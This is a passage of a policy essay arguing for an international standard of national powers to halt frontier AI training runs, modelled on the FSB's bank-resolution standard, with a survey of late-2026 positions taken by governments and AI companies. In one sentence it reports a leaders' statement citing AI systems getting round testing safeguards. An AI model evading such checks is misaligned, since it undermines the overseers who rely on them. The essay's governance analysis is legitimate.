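None of these proposals is a standard of minimum halt powers. Chatham House comes closest by recommending domestic emergency powers, but it does not set out a common list that states would adopt and then review one another against. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, calls for something similar, an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development internationally. Barnett and Scher want it to lead to a halt. Supporters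 of a standard modelled on the Key Attributes could stop short of calling for a halt, which would make their proposal weaker but perhaps easier to accept.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

Public calls for international action became much more frequent in the second half of 2026. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories wanted the means to slow down, which is closer to a standby power than to an immediate pause.

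In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is on the Finnish president's website and refers to recent cases of AI systems getting round testing safeguards and exploiting vulnerabilities.

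The heads of two leading American developers spoke to the Security Council meeting that same week. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to evaluate frontier models. Both proposals would help officials decide when to halt development, but neither, as Xinhua reports it, would give them the power to halt it.

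The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from 9 November, mentions stopping AI more explicitly. In the version published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to build mechanisms for shutting down the models they control, including during training and internal use. The governments do not promise to create a power to order such shutdowns. They recognise the need for clear rules on responsibility for large-scale damage and commit to safe channels for whistleblowers.

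A working shutdown mechanism would make a halt order much quicker to carry out, so the promise is useful preparation. But the developer would still decide when to use the mechanism, so it would not count under the FSB's approach to bank powers.

The Dutch government's page lists nine countries as signatories of the Paris Call, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign by either count, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Stanciuc also reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considered it too weak.

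Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. That would be very fast for the UN. The FSB took about two years to produce the Key Attributes after the G20's request at Pittsburgh, even though it had far fewer members and a recent disaster had given them a strong reason to act.

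### The two states that matter most

The American position is the main obstacle to anything called global oversight. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States would have no part in a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). He said the country would watch the technology closely but encourage it rather than rein it in.

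American practice is less hands-off. The same administration took two models offline in June and now requires licences for some foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. It seems comfortable with stopping AI work when Washington makes the decision under US law. A standard under which each state wrote its own halt law, with no international regulator, would fit that attitude better than most proposals do, though it would still need a president or Congress that wanted such a law.

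China's signals are more encouraging but hard to interpret. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the *Qiushi* essay the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). An essay in a party journal can prepare officials for a change of policy, but it can also require nothing of the leadership, and it commits China to no particular law. China's absence from the Paris Call early in the same month suggests that concern about the risk does not lead it to sign whatever others have drafted.

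The G20 may offer a better forum, since the United States and China both belong to it and its leaders endorsed the Key Attributes. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, when it holds the presidency. The G20 works by consensus, so either country could still block the idea, but Britain could raise it without creating a new body.

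### Why the FSB would not write it

The FSB is unlikely to write the standard. Its work on AI focuses mainly on how financial firms use the technology and on the cyberattacks it may make easier. The FSB reported that members at its June 2026 meeting in London worried that frontier models could sharply increase cyber risk and that rushed software fixes might create new problems.

In August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, also governor of the Bank of England, asked governments to support the safe release and deployment of these models as a priority. The FSB (2026) added that it was considering what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". Its October letter to G20 finance ministers accompanied a finished set of practices for responsible AI adoption by the financial system. Basar (2026), in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*, reports that safe adoption will stay on the FSB's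 agenda next year.

Central bankers know how to close firms over a weekend but have no special ability to judge an AI training run. Chatham House suggests extending the FSB's crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, which is a sensible use of FSB members' expertise. A halt standard would need a separate group from the agencies that test AI models and control chip exports, though that group could perhaps use the FSB's methods.

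The FSB developed the practices on AI adoption at the request of the American G20 presidency. The request is a hopeful sign because it came from an administration that rejects global control of AI but was still willing to ask an international body for non-binding advice, at least about using AI rather than stopping it.

### State control of research

Critics would have good reason to worry that a standard would encourage governments already inclined to misuse such powers. If an international standard recommended that every state be able to stop AI research, an authoritarian government could cite the standard to justify closing a university laboratory or a company that had embarrassed it. A democratic government might expand the power more slowly, for instance by lowering the threshold each time it renewed the law, until ordinary researchers needed permission to work.

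The usual reply is that such governments can already halt AI development. China can suspend business activities in an emergency, and the Emirati authorities can probably stop a data centre with a phone call. A standard might even restrain these governments by attaching published conditions to a power they now use without any. This is partly convincing, but international approval can matter to officials and judges even when the power already exists. A government can also cite the standard to justify the power and ignore its conditions.

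Political abuse is the more immediate danger in countries with stronger courts. The US government may have had good reasons for its unpublished June order to Anthropic, but outsiders could not tell. A government that wanted to punish a company that criticized it, or help a friendly one, could have sent much the same letter.

A standard could grade safeguards along with the power itself, so that a state whose halt law didn't require published reasons, a time limit or court review would get a poor grade. This would be the right design if every state were certain to join, but China would probably fail a strict test of judicial independence and might stay out. Without China, the standard would do little about the AI race. If the drafters relaxed the test to bring China in, they would be endorsing a halt power that no court there was likely to check. The FSB never faced such a hard choice, because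 governments had less to gain from misusing a power over failing banks.

A compromise could require every government to publish its reasons for a halt and set a fixed expiry date, but let each country decide the form of court review. Reviewers could then at least count the halts each government had ordered and compare the explanations. Companies in countries with weak courts would still have little protection.

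### Paper powers

People who want AI development to slow down have a different complaint. A government could pass a halt law, receive a good grade and let its developers carry on as before. Ministers could even cite the law as evidence that they had dealt with the problem. Lifland, who wants a pause as soon as possible, would presumably consider several years of negotiating standby powers a waste of time.

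States that adopt a halt power might still not use it. Italy and Germany had bail-in laws when they put public money into large banks, and Switzerland left a fully prepared plan unused. A halt power might also encourage risk, because a developer that believed the government could stop a dangerous run at any moment might start runs it would otherwise have avoided. If the halt then failed, because officials hesitated or the model weights had already left the country, everyone would be worse off than if the developer had been more careful from the beginning.

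A binding limit on AI development would require many of the same powers as the standard. A state that signed a treaty banning large training runs would have to be able to find them, stop them and secure the model weights, and it would need time to write the necessary laws and train inspectors. Work on the standard would therefore still be useful if governments later agreed to a binding limit.

The risk of delay depends on what governments would do without the standard. If the United States and China were close to a binding treaty, a weaker standard might give both an easy way to avoid it. But the American president rejects global control and China is unwilling to open its developers' files, so a treaty seems unlikely soon. The more likely alternative for the next few years is that neither country has a clear law for stopping a training run.
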